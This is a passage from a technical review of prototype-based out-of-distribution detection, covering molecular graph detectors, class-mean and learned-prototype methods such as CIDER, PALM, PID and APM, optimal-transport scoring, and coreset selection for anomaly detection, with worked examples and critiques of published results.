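The result is encouraging for speed, because fewer prototypes mean fewer comparisons. If each comparison took 0.006 seconds, as in the earlier hypothetical example, scoring a molecule would take 0.47 seconds with 79 prototypes and 0.1 seconds with 16. Shen and colleagues argue that the number of prototypes matters little because together they still represent the whole training set.

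Another possible explanation is that two prototypes are enough for these datasets because the OOD molecules differ from ID ones in some general way, such as size. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Two prototypes can't resemble every kind of ID molecule in a varied collection, so a dataset with many separate groups of ID molecules might need more prototypes.

Shen and colleagues also varied the FGW weight $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 on two datasets. The equal weighting of 0.5 worked best.

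### Graph detectors from 2025 and 2026

In their survey of 63 methods for OOD detection on graphs, Cai and colleagues place PGR-MOOD with detectors that learn from synthetic outliers. This fits PGR-MOOD's use of artificial OOD molecules, but ablations of PGR-MOOD suggest that these molecules aren't its most important component. The survey's experiments use synthetic graphs, so they don't retest the results on drug molecules.

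Cai and colleagues also warn against comparing scores from different papers, because studies differ in what they count as OOD and in whether a detector can learn from the test graphs. Studies of newer detectors differ in both ways. Several use ten pairs of datasets, with one dataset in each pair treated as ID and the other as OOD. One pair combines Tox21's toxicity data with SIDER's data on drug side effects. The DrugOOD and GOOD benchmarks instead split a single dataset into ID and OOD parts.

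*Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses those pairs to test BaCa, which keeps updating its stored examples during testing. BaCa uses scores from a trained graph network to sort each batch into likely ID and likely OOD graphs. For each group, it estimates how likely different kinds of node are to be connected, mixes these estimates and generates new graphs from them. It stores the embeddings of these graphs in two fixed-length dictionaries, one for ID and one for OOD, with preference for examples near the boundary between the groups. A new graph's OOD score rises if it resembles entries in the OOD dictionary and falls if it resembles entries in the ID dictionary.

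BaCa's average AUROC over the ten pairs was 0.853, compared with 0.787 for GOOD-D. The dictionaries helped much more on some pairs than on others. They raised AUROC from 0.776 to 0.865 on the PTC-MR and MUTAG pair, but only from 0.930 to 0.942 on the BZR and COX2 pair.

Comparing a graph with a stored entry takes far less computation in BaCa than in PGR-MOOD, because BaCa stores embeddings and doesn't need an FGW search. But BaCa also has to generate graphs and train a small part of its scoring system during testing. PGR-MOOD avoids this by fixing its bank of stored entries in advance.

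Updating the dictionaries also makes a graph's score depend on the graphs that came before it. If the initial network misclassifies an unfamiliar group as ID, BaCa can store examples based on that mistake. The tests used equal numbers of ID and OOD graphs, which gave both dictionaries plenty of examples, but a real drug screen might contain few OOD molecules. Hou and colleagues do not cite PGR-MOOD or include it among their baselines.

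*Redundancy-Aware Test-Time Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RedOUT, which also moves computation to test time. RedOUT converts each test graph into a tree that keeps the graph's main structure, then trains an encoder for those trees while leaving the original network unchanged.

*Learning to Explore* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes to guide training but not to produce the final score, so testing doesn't involve searching a prototype bank. Its method, PGOS (Policy-Guided Outlier Synthesis), learns prototype embeddings that divide ID graphs into clusters. A reinforcement-learning agent explores the gaps between clusters, with a penalty for getting too close to one. PGOS decodes the points the agent visits into artificial OOD graphs and uses them to train GOOD-D.

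Sun and colleagues use artificial outliers more deliberately than PGR-MOOD does. Removing the agent lowered AUROC by 17.3 percentage points on BZR and COX2. They also found that, unlike in PGR-MOOD, too few prototypes hurt accuracy, because having few clusters made the outliers less useful.

PGOS averaged an AUROC of 0.834 on the same ten pairs as BaCa, but its lead over GOOD-D is hard to judge because the published figures for GOOD-D differ. On BZR and COX2, for example, Sun and colleagues list GOOD-D at 0.758, while the BaCa paper lists it at 0.930. On all ten pairs, Sun and colleagues' figures for GOOD-D match, after rounding, the BaCa paper's figures for GLocalKD, so one of the tables probably has a mislabeled row. PGOS's average lead over GOOD-D is either 0.112 or 0.047, depending on which figures are used. Sun and colleagues cite PGR-MOOD but don't rerun it, so their results don't show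 whether PGOS or PGR-MOOD is more accurate.

### A return to scoring each molecule with a diffusion model

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* tested a detector that runs a diffusion model on every input. The training data contained 10,510 complexes of drug-like molecules bound to proteins, and the tests included complexes from seven protein families absent from the training data. The paper doesn't compare its detector with PGR-MOOD.

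The diffusion model's likelihood was unreliable on its own. It was higher for complexes from one unseen family, the carbonic anhydrases, than for the training data, probably because their bound molecules were small and simple. Combining the likelihood with the 18 measurements of the diffusion path gave an AUROC of 0.951 on that family. The combined detector averaged 0.836 across the seven families and CASF2016, a benchmark with a milder shift.

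The paper also tested five simpler detectors on embeddings from a network that predicts how strongly a molecule binds. One of them measured the distance to the nearest training examples. The best of the five on each dataset averaged 0.779 and beat the diffusion detector on two of the eight datasets. The largest difference was on a family of transporter proteins, where the best embedding detector scored 0.919 and the diffusion detector 0.639.

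The diffusion detector has an important advantage in this comparison. Its final step fits one density to ID examples and another to OOD examples from the kind of shift being tested, although the diffusion model itself needs no OOD examples. The embedding detectors learn only from ID data. PGR-MOOD needs no OOD examples at any stage, so it is easier to use when nobody knows what the unfamiliar molecules will look like.

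The same experiments also measured whether predictions are worse for unfamiliar inputs, which the PGR-MOOD tests did not. Across eight datasets, excluding the carbonic anhydrases, lower median likelihood was associated with larger average errors in predicted binding strength, with a correlation of −0.88. A similar test would be useful for PGR-MOOD, because a chemist mainly needs to know which predictions to distrust, and the prediction for a molecule with a new scaffold may still be accurate.

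## How is a prototype bank built from learned features?

A prototype bank of learned features stores embeddings instead of whole objects. Comparing an input with a prototype takes one dot product, which multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds the results. With embeddings of 512 numbers and a bank of 100 prototypes, comparing an input with the whole bank takes 51,200 multiplications. PGR-MOOD's solver does about as much work in a single round of matching one 30-atom molecule with one 30-atom prototype.

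Most of the test time therefore goes to the encoder. Even a small image network such as ResNet-18 performs hundreds of millions of multiplications per image. But if the encoder is part of the classifier that the detector protects, it has to run anyway, and the detector adds almost no computation.

A builder can make prototypes by averaging features from an already trained network, or can train the network and its prototypes together. Joint training takes far more computation at build time, yet most methods that use it don't compare test inputs with the prototypes.

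### One mean per class

The simplest bank holds the average embedding of each class. *Prototype Fusion* builds such a bank at each of several layers of a trained classifier, because earlier layers hold information about the image that the last layer may lose. The build has three steps:

1. Run a small set of labelled ID images through the network and record the output of each chosen layer.
2. Average each output over all positions in the image, which leaves one number per channel, and scale the resulting vector to length 1.
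3. Average the vectors of each class and scale the average to length 1.

Write $z_\ell(x)$ for the scaled vector of input $x$ at layer $\ell$, $p_{\ell,c}$ for the prototype of class $c$ at that layer, and $L$ for the number of layers. The OOD score is

$$s(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell} \max_{c} \; z_\ell(x)\cdot p_{\ell,c},$$

so a higher score means more OOD. The dot product equals the cosine similarity because all the vectors have length 1. The formula picks the best class separately at each layer, so an input that resembles cats at one layer and trucks at the next can still pass as ID.

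Here is a small example with one layer, two classes and two-dimensional embeddings:

| Class | Embeddings | Average | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) | (0.87, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.87) | (0, 1) |

The detector then scores two test points:

| Test point | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
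| (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The six original embeddings have scores of 0 or 0.2, so a threshold of 0.3 would accept all six and the first test point but flag the second. If a second layer gave the two test points best similarities of 0.90 and 0.40, their average similarities over both layers would be 0.93 and 0.50, giving scores of 0.07 and 0.50.

*Prototype Fusion* uses the last three stages of the network. In a ResNet-18, these stages have 128, 256 and 512 channels, so the bank stores 896 numbers per class, or about 360 kilobytes for 100 classes.

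A prototype bank can be built from few labelled images. With CIFAR-100 as ID, using 5% of the training data, about 25 images per class, gave most of the gain, and accuracy peaked when around 25% of the data was used. Using three stages worked better than using only the last one on all three ID datasets, and weighting the stages equally worked better than favouring the early, middle or late ones. The ablations keep the number of prototypes fixed at one per class and layer.

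With CIFAR-10 as ID, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.950 and an FPR95 between 22% and 23% over five OOD datasets. The next best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.927. Results on individual pairs of datasets are less consistent. The table compares the method with MSP, the classifier's highest class probability, on a ResNet-18.

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC, *Prototype Fusion* | AUROC, MSP | FPR95, *Prototype Fusion* | FPR95, MSP |
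|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.989 | 0.936 | 5.9% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.888 | 50.3% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.955 | 0.729 | 22.3% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.745 | 0.756 | 79.8% | 77.3% |

Class means were much better than MSP at recognising house numbers and slightly worse at telling the two CIFAR datasets apart. Earlier layers respond to texture and colour, which probably helps with house numbers but not with two similar collections of photographs.

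*Prototype Fusion* also contains an averaging error. With CIFAR-100 as ID and a different network, DenseNet-100, it lists an average AUROC of 0.889, but the two underlying results, 0.676 and 0.963, average 0.820. Two competing detectors have similar errors in the same part of the table. After correction, LaREx, which scores the uncertainty of a network's internal features, has the highest average, 0.843. LaREx also had the higher AUROC on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 (0.890 versus 0.870), although *Prototype Fusion* had the lower FPR95 (43.0% versus 45.6%).

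### Training the encoder around its prototypes

Averaging features into prototypes can't correct for an encoder that places OOD inputs close to ID ones. In *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that after a standard training method on CIFAR-10, the average angle between ID and OOD embeddings was just under 30 degrees. Their method, CIDER, trains the encoder so that each class clusters closely around its own prototype and the prototypes spread out over the unit sphere.

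CIDER models each class with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve for points on a sphere:

$$p(z) = Z(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu\cdot z}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the class prototype, $\kappa$ sets how tightly the class gathers around it, and $Z(\kappa)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. CIDER uses $\kappa = 10$, which gives an embedding at the prototype about 148 times the density of one 60 degrees away.

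Two losses shape the encoder. The compactness loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an embedding's correct class, so it falls as embeddings approach their own prototype. The dispersion loss falls as prototypes move away from each other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \log\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e^{\kappa\,\mu_i\cdot\mu_j}\right),$$

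where $C$ is the number of classes.

A two-class example shows why compactness isn't enough. Suppose an embedding has a similarity of 0.9 to its own prototype and 0.5 to the other one, and the prototypes have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. The model gives the correct class a probability of 0.98, so the compactness loss is only 0.02 and barely changes the encoder. The dispersion loss is 5 and drops to 0 once the prototypes are at right angles. The extra separation makes little difference to classification, but it can help detect OOD inputs, whose embeddings often fall between ID classes. A fox's embedding, for example, might land between the cats and the dogs, and moving the cat and dog prototypes apart leaves it further from both.

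The prototypes have to keep up with an encoder that changes throughout training. Recomputing every class mean after each update would be slow, so CIDER uses a moving average. Whenever an embedding $z$ of class $c$ comes up in training, it applies

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \text{normalise}\big(\alpha\,\mu_c + (1-\alpha)\,z\big),$$

where "normalise" scales the result back to length 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a prototype at (1, 0) and an embedding at (0.8, 0.6) give a new prototype at about (0.998, 0.061). The prototype has turned 3.5 degrees towards an embedding 37 degrees away, so one unusual example has little influence.

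Moving averages work poorly at the start of training, when the embeddings don't yet represent the classes. *Proto-OOD* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses them in a network that locates objects in photographs. On one dataset, it starts collecting prototypes only after 40 epochs, or passes through the training data. *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies them to three-dimensional driving scenes. It updates the prototypes from the start but doesn't use a class's prototype until a warm-up period is over and the class's features are compact enough.

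CIDER's prototypes shape the encoder, but by default its detector does not use them. Instead, it stores the training embeddings and scores an input by its distance to the $k$-th nearest training example. With CIFAR-100 as ID and five far-OOD datasets, CIDER reached an AUROC of 0.877 and an FPR95 of 46.9%. KNN+, which uses the same kind of score without CIDER's losses, had 0.861 and 60.2%.

### Several prototypes per class

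A single prototype can misrepresent a class that contains distinct groups. In the earlier example with ID values of −1 and +1, one prototype at their average reversed the order of ID and OOD inputs.

Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore give each class $K$ prototypes in a method called PALM. The density of a class becomes a weighted sum of von Mises-Fisher distributions:

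$$p(z \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, Z(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, p_k\cdot z}.$$

The weight $w_k$ is the share of the embedding that belongs to prototype $p_k$. PALM's main loss pulls each embedding towards the prototypes with the largest weights for it. Another loss draws prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

PALM uses the Sinkhorn algorithm to balance how embeddings are assigned to prototypes, because assigning each embedding to its nearest prototype could leave one prototype with almost the whole class. The algorithm starts from a table of $e^{\,p_k\cdot z/\epsilon}$ with a row for each prototype and a column for each embedding, where a smaller $\epsilon$ gives sharper assignments. It then rescales the rows so that every prototype has the same total, rescales the columns so that every embedding has the same total, and repeats until both conditions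 hold.

For example, two embeddings might both match prototype A better than prototype B, with entries in the ratio 24 to 1 for the first embedding and 3 to 2 for the second.

| Prototype | Embedding 1, unbalanced | Embedding 2, unbalanced | Total | Embedding 1, balanced | Embedding 2, balanced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

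After balancing, the second embedding is assigned mostly to B because its initial assignment to A was weaker than the first embedding's. The moving average uses these assignments as weights, so B moves mainly towards the second embedding.

Giving each prototype an equal total suits a class whose groups are about the same size. If 90% of a class belongs to one group and 10% to another, balancing assigns some of the larger group to the smaller group's prototype. PALM limits this misassignment by keeping only a few prototypes for each embedding.

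Lu and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.938 for PALM with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset. Two later papers list PALM's AUROC as 0.925 and its FPR95 as 33.4%, still far better than CIDER's results.

### Splitting and removing prototypes

PALM gives every class the same number of prototypes, although pictures of apples probably vary less than pictures of forests. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents PID, a method that changes the number during training, with one rule for adding prototypes and another for removing them.

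PID adds prototypes by splitting existing ones. It measures each prototype's spread $v_k$, the average squared distance of its assigned examples from their mean. If the spread stays above twice the average for the prototype's class, PID splits the prototype in two along the direction in which its examples vary most. For example, if the prototypes in a class have spreads of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the average is 0.3, and the third prototype splits because 0.7 is more than 0.6.

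However varied a class is, this rule can add prototypes to it only if it starts with at least three. A single prototype's spread always equals the average, and the larger of two spreads can never exceed twice their average.

To remove prototypes, PID computes a boundary score for each one:

$$B_k = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest prototype of another class}}{\text{distance to the nearest prototype of the same class}}.$$

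PID deletes prototypes that score below 2.5. This rule is better understood as a way to clear the borders between classes. Peng, Yu and colleagues describe it as removing redundancy, but the formula protects near-duplicates. For example, two prototypes might both be 0.5 away from another class. If the first has its nearest neighbour in its own class at a distance of 0.1, it scores 5 and stays. If the second has its nearest at 0.25, it scores 2 and PID deletes it, although it may be the only prototype for an unusual group.

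PID trains for 500 epochs. It adds prototypes from epoch 200 to 250 and removes them from epoch 250 to 300, pausing for five epochs after each change. On CIFAR-100, the number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168. If every class kept at least one prototype, at least 32 of the 100 classes ended up with exactly one.

| Version of PID | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.939 | 25.3% |
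| Without removing | 0.913 | 34.4% |
| Without adding | 0.904 | 41.2% |
| Without either | 0.898 | 43.0% |

Both rules seem to help, though removing prototypes without adding any helps little. The version without either rule should resemble PALM, which also has a fixed number of prototypes, yet its FPR95 is almost ten percentage points higher than PALM's. Some of PID's gain may therefore come from making up for losses caused by other parts of its design.

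PID is also hard to tune. Its FPR95 is 25.3% when the splitting threshold is 2.0 times the average spread, but 36.7% at 1.9 and 38.6% at 2.1, both worse than PALM. Someone building the bank without OOD examples would have no obvious way to find the right value.

### Choosing the number before training

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, decide the number of prototypes per class once, before training. Their method, APM, runs the training images through DINOv2, a large pretrained image encoder. For each class, it fits mixtures of different numbers of bell curves to the features and picks the number $k$ with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

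$$\text{BIC}(k) = N_k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}_k.$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the mixture, $n$ is the number of images in the class, and $\hat{L}_k$ is the likelihood of the best fit. More curves always allow a closer fit, so the $N_k \ln n$ term penalizes each extra parameter. With CIFAR-100's 500 training images per class, a curve that adds 100 parameters has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 311 to be included. APM then trains the encoder much as PALM does, with the chosen number of prototypes for each class.

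APM mainly addresses collisions, where prototypes of different classes end up in almost the same place. In a PALM model with six prototypes per class, Peng, Zhou and colleagues counted 55 collisions, mostly between similar classes such as leopards and tigers or roses and tulips. They then tested several ways of choosing how many prototypes each class gets.

| Prototypes per class | AUROC | FPR95 | Collisions |
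|---|---|---|---|
| Six for every class (PALM) | 0.925 | 33.4% | 55 |
| Random numbers | 0.918 | 32.7% | 25 |
| The BIC numbers, shuffled between classes | 0.924 | 30.8% | 18 |
| The BIC numbers (APM) | 0.926 | 30.1% | 0 |

They conclude that matching the right number of prototypes to the right class is the cornerstone of APM's success. The collision counts support this, but the detection results give it little support. Shuffling the numbers among classes keeps 2.6 of the 3.3 percentage points by which APM improves on PALM's FPR95. The remaining 0.7 points are within the published uncertainty of 1.3 points on APM's figure. In a chart in the same paper, APM outperforms every fixed number of prototypes it is compared with.

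The two papers report the same figures for the older methods, so one table can combine their results. All of these detectors use a ResNet-34 with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, and each result is an average over five far-OOD datasets. APEX is APM with an adjusted score.

| Method | Prototypes per class during training | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN+ | none | 0.861 | 60.2% |
| CIDER | 1 | 0.872 | 47.0% |
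| PALM | 6 | 0.925 | 33.4% |
| APM | set by BIC | 0.926 | 30.1% |
| APEX | set by BIC | 0.929 | 29.3% |
| PID | 1.7 on average at the end | 0.939 | 25.3% |

The gains are smaller on near-OOD data, both for class means from an ordinary classifier and for a purpose-trained encoder. Over four near-OOD datasets, PID averaged an AUROC of 0.800 and PALM 0.798, while APEX reached 0.810. With CIFAR-10 as OOD, PID scored 0.677, well below plain MSP's 0.763.

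### Where the learned prototypes go at test time

PID and APM don't score inputs by their nearest learned prototype either. During training, a small extra network projects the encoder's features onto a sphere in 128 dimensions, and the prototypes live there. At test time, both methods go back to the features before that projection and use the Mahalanobis distance, the spread-scaled distance from a mean that Denouden and colleagues added to an autoencoder's reconstruction error. APEX computes

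$$s(x) = \min_{c} \frac{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}{1 + a\,\text{Conf}(c)},$$

where $h$ is the feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the mean of class $c$, $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes, and $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Higher scores mean more OOD.

APEX keeps the learned prototypes only in the confidence term $\text{Conf}(c)$. This term is larger for classes whose prototypes lie close to their own examples and far from other classes. A larger value makes the detector accept inputs near that class more readily. The term also grows with the number of prototypes. For $K$ prototypes of equal quality $Q$, it equals $Q + \tau_q \ln K$, where $\tau_q$ is a fixed setting. The detector therefore accepts inputs more readily near classes identified as varied using BIC, which seems reasonable. The whole adjustment lowered FPR95 by 0.8 percentage points.

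A class that had several prototypes in training has a single mean when the detector runs. The extra prototypes help by producing a better encoder, so these experiments provide little evidence about how many prototypes a detector should store. The final bank is about the same size whether training used 168 prototypes or 600. For 100 classes and 512 features, the class means and the covariance matrix take about 1.3 megabytes.

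### Scoring a batch with optimal transport

*Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2024) again uses plain class means and an already trained classifier, but changes the scoring rule. Its detector, POT, scores a whole batch of inputs together, 512 by default.

Each class mean $\eta_i$ starts with a weight equal to its class's share of the training data. Each of the $m$ inputs in the batch, with embeddings $z_j$, has to receive a weight of $1/m$. POT looks for the transport plan $\gamma$ that moves all the weight from the class means to the inputs over the shortest total distance:

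$$\min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \lVert \eta_i - z_j \rVert \, \gamma_{ij}.$$

The Sinkhorn algorithm quickly finds an approximate solution. Each input $j$ contributes $T_j = \sum_i \lVert \eta_i - z_j \rVert\,\gamma_{ij}$ to the total weighted distance. An OOD input is far from every class mean, so any weight it receives must travel far.

This cost isn't useful for a batch of one, because every class mean must send all its weight to the only input, which makes the cost the average distance from that input to the class means. Suppose two equally common classes have means at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table gives the cost per unit of weight for an ID input at the first mean and an OOD input halfway between the two means, ignoring the Sinkhorn approximation.

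| Batch | Cost of the ID input | Cost of the OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| The ID input alone | 0.71 | – |
| The OOD input alone | – | 0.71 |
| Both together | 0 | 0.71 |
| Two copies of the ID input | 0.71 each | – |

When the two inputs are scored together, they are ranked correctly, because the ID input takes all its weight from the mean it coincides with. The last row shows a risk that remains with larger batches. If a batch contains only one class, the missing class's weight must still be assigned to inputs in the batch, so ordinary inputs get high costs. This might happen with a camera that records only cars for an hour.

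POT also uses the batch to estimate where OOD data lies. It computes the batch's average embedding $M$ and, for each class mean $\eta_i$, places an artificial outlier beyond $M$ at $\eta_i + \omega(M - \eta_i)$, with $\omega > 1$. OOD inputs shift $M$ towards themselves, so the outliers should be near them. The final score is the transport cost from the class means minus the transport cost from the outliers.

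This step also fails for a single input, because $M$ is then the input itself. If the outliers have the same weights as the class means, the final score is $(2-\omega)\,T$. At $\omega = 2$ every input scores zero, and above that the order reverses. The problem is milder for a large batch with very few OOD inputs, where $M$ is almost the same as the ID average and no longer points towards the OOD data.

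On ImageNet with a vision transformer, POT averaged an AUROC of 0.968 on far-OOD data with batches of 512 and 0.932 with batches of 32. Larger batches may better represent the overall test data, according to the version published in 2025.

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC, POT | FPR95, POT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.967 | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.865 | 44.3% |
| ImageNet | far | 0.968 | 15.6% |
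| ImageNet | near | 0.840 | 60.2% |

On the near-OOD pair with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, POT reached 0.875 and MSP 0.785, while the other prototype methods fell below MSP. A batch seems to contain information about similar classes that no single input does. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because most of the other detectors score each input alone. Ke and colleagues also used 1,000 OOD images from Tiny ImageNet to choose $\omega$ and the Sinkhorn setting, and one of the two near-OOD test sets contained different images from the same collection.

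POT always uses one prototype per class, and its ablations don't vary that number. They do test the case where the classifier is available but its training data isn't. POT can then use the weight vectors in the classifier's last layer as prototypes, since there is one per class. On CIFAR-100, this lowered AUROC from 0.967 to 0.943 on far-OOD data and from 0.865 to 0.848 on near-OOD data.

POT's class means stay fixed while the batch changes. Other detectors change the bank during testing. For example, *DynProto* (2026) builds prototypes of OOD inputs.

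### Labels and retraining

Most prototype banks of this kind require class labels, and several also require a newly trained encoder, whereas reconstruction requires neither labels nor a classifier.

| Method | Class labels | Retraining | What the detector compares an input with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prototype Fusion* | a small labelled set | no | class means at several layers |
| CIDER | yes | yes | stored training embeddings |
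| PALM | yes, with an unlabelled variant | yes | training embeddings or class means |
| PID | yes | yes | means, by Mahalanobis distance |
| APM and APEX | yes | yes | class means, by Mahalanobis distance |
| POT | yes, or the classifier's weights | no | class means, a batch at a time |

Training for 500 epochs on CIFAR-100's 50,000 images takes 25 million forward passes through the encoder, each followed by a backward pass to update it. *Prototype Fusion* can build a good bank for the same dataset much faster, using about 2,500 forward passes.

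Retraining can also increase test time. If the new encoder runs alongside the one inside the protected classifier, every input needs a second encoder pass, and the second network takes up memory. Replacing the original encoder instead may change the classifier's accuracy.

When the protected model is a classifier, its training data is already labeled, so building the prototype bank requires no extra labeling. The need for class labels is an obstacle for other models. For example, a network that predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein is trained on numerical values, so there are no classes to average.

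Lu and colleagues extended PALM to unlabelled ID data. A builder can avoid training altogether by clustering the embeddings of a general-purpose encoder such as DINOv2, or by keeping a spread-out selection of them, known as a coreset. This approach also needs no labels, but it depends on an encoder that someone else trained on other data. Reconstruction detectors can have the same dependence, because scores such as LPIPS also come from a pretrained network.

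## How many prototypes are enough, and what do they miss?

A bank has enough prototypes when every kind of ID input lies closer to a prototype than OOD inputs do. The number needed depends on how varied the ID data is and how close OOD inputs come to it. The detector wrongly flags ID inputs that the bank doesn't represent, and it misses OOD inputs that lie close to a misplaced prototype.

### What the covering radius guarantees

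A bank's coverage at distance $r$ is the share of ID data within $r$ of at least one prototype. Its covering radius is the smallest $r$ that covers the whole training set.

Write $d(x, X)$ for the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest example in the training set $X$, and $d(x, P)$ for its distance to the nearest prototype in the bank $P$. Both are OOD scores, and higher means more OOD. If all the prototypes are training examples and the covering radius is $r$, then for every input

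$$d(x, X) \;\le\; d(x, P) \;\le\; d(x, X) + r.$$

The first inequality holds because every prototype is also a training example, so the nearest prototype can't be closer than the nearest training example. The second follows from the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Let $y$ be the training example nearest to $x$, and let $p$ be a prototype within $r$ of $y$. Then

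$$d(x, P) \le d(x, p) \le d(x, y) + d(y, p) \le d(x, X) + r.$$

Suppose a detector stores every training example and flags any input more than 2 away from the nearest one. Its builder then replaces the full set with a bank of prototypes whose covering radius is 0.5, and either keeps the threshold at 2 or raises it to 2.5.

| Distance to the training set | Full set, threshold 2 | Bank, threshold 2 | Bank, threshold 2.5 |
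|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 1.5 to 2 | accepts | may flag | accepts |
| 2 to 2.5 | flags | flags | may accept |
| above 2.5 | flags | flags | flags |

With the old threshold, the bank catches every OOD input that the full set would catch, but it may add false alarms. The higher threshold prevents these added false alarms, but the bank may then miss some of those OOD inputs. If the builder resets the threshold so that 95% of held-out ID inputs pass, the new value will be between 2 and 2.5, because each ID score rises by at most 0.5.

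Uneven coverage can lower AUROC by raising the scores of some ID inputs more than those of OOD inputs. If every score rose by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, and so would AUROC.

The guarantee requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Straight-line distances and angles do, but squared distances don't. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, which is more than the sum of the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, which is 2. PGR-MOOD's FGW distance also squares differences, so the bound doesn't directly apply to it. The first inequality can also fail for averaged or generated prototypes, because they aren't training examples.

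### Choosing prototypes greedily

The k-centre problem is to find the bank of a given size with the smallest covering radius. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Roth, Pemula and colleagues therefore used a greedy approximation for PatchCore, the defect detector that stores embeddings of image patches (*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, 2021). The approximation selects a coreset, a small subset that stands in for the full dataset.

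The greedy method starts with one example and repeatedly adds the training example furthest from its nearest prototype. Take the seven points 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, and start at 0:

| Bank size | Point added | Covering radius | Smallest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The greedy radius is never more than twice the smallest radius possible with the same number of prototypes. Suppose the method stops with $k$ prototypes and a radius of $r$. Those prototypes and the training example furthest from them make $k + 1$ points, and any two of them are at least $r$ apart, because the method always added the furthest point. In any bank of $k$ prototypes, at least two of these points must share the same nearest prototype. By the triangle inequality, at least one of the two is $r/2$ or more from that prototype, so no bank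 of that size can have a radius below $r/2$.

Roth and colleagues found that on MVTec AD's product photographs, a greedily selected bank of 1% of the patches reached an AUROC of 0.990, compared with 0.991 for the full set. The detector misclassified 49 of the 1,725 test images with the 1% bank and 42 with a 25% bank. Much of the full set was redundant, since the tests used fewer than 30% of its entries but nearly 95% of those in the 1% bank. Random selection did worse and, in a two-dimensional illustration, missed whole clusters.

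Selecting prototypes takes a lot of memory while the bank is being built, because the standard method collects every candidate before choosing any (*Mahalanobis PatchCore*, 2026). In the setup described in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026), a typical product category gives about 200,000 patches with 1,536 numbers each, which take up 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A bank that keeps 1% of the patches takes up about 12 megabytes.

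### Why outliers attract prototypes

The greedy method picks points that are far from the others, which includes mistakes in the training data. If someone adds a faulty example at 40 to the seven points above, the method picks 0 and then 40. The cluster from 10 to 12 gets no prototype until the third pick, and the detector accepts OOD inputs near 40.

Even the best solution to the k-centre problem, not just the greedy approximation, has to include any outlier further than $r$ from every other training example, because only a prototype of its own can cover it. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey, notes that most coreset methods assume clean data. Even with clean photographs, a greedy selection can be full of untypical images. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows one that includes an overexposed sunset and birds half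 hidden by bushes.

Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, measured the effect by adding images of defective products until they made up about 5% of the training images. They then built banks with 1% of the patches. Patches showing defects were 16 to 41 times as common in the greedy banks as in the training data, depending on the dataset and encoder, so these banks contained 16% to 41% of all defective patches. Random selection kept defective patches at their original share.

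Chae and colleagues then filtered the images before the greedy selection. They scored each image by how well patches from other training images could reproduce its patches, and kept the better-scoring half. Almost no defective patches reached the bank, and average precision in marking defective pixels rose in all 12 comparisons, with an average gain in each setting of between 0.4 and 4.3 percentage points. But it rose in only 89 of 162 comparisons for individual product categories.

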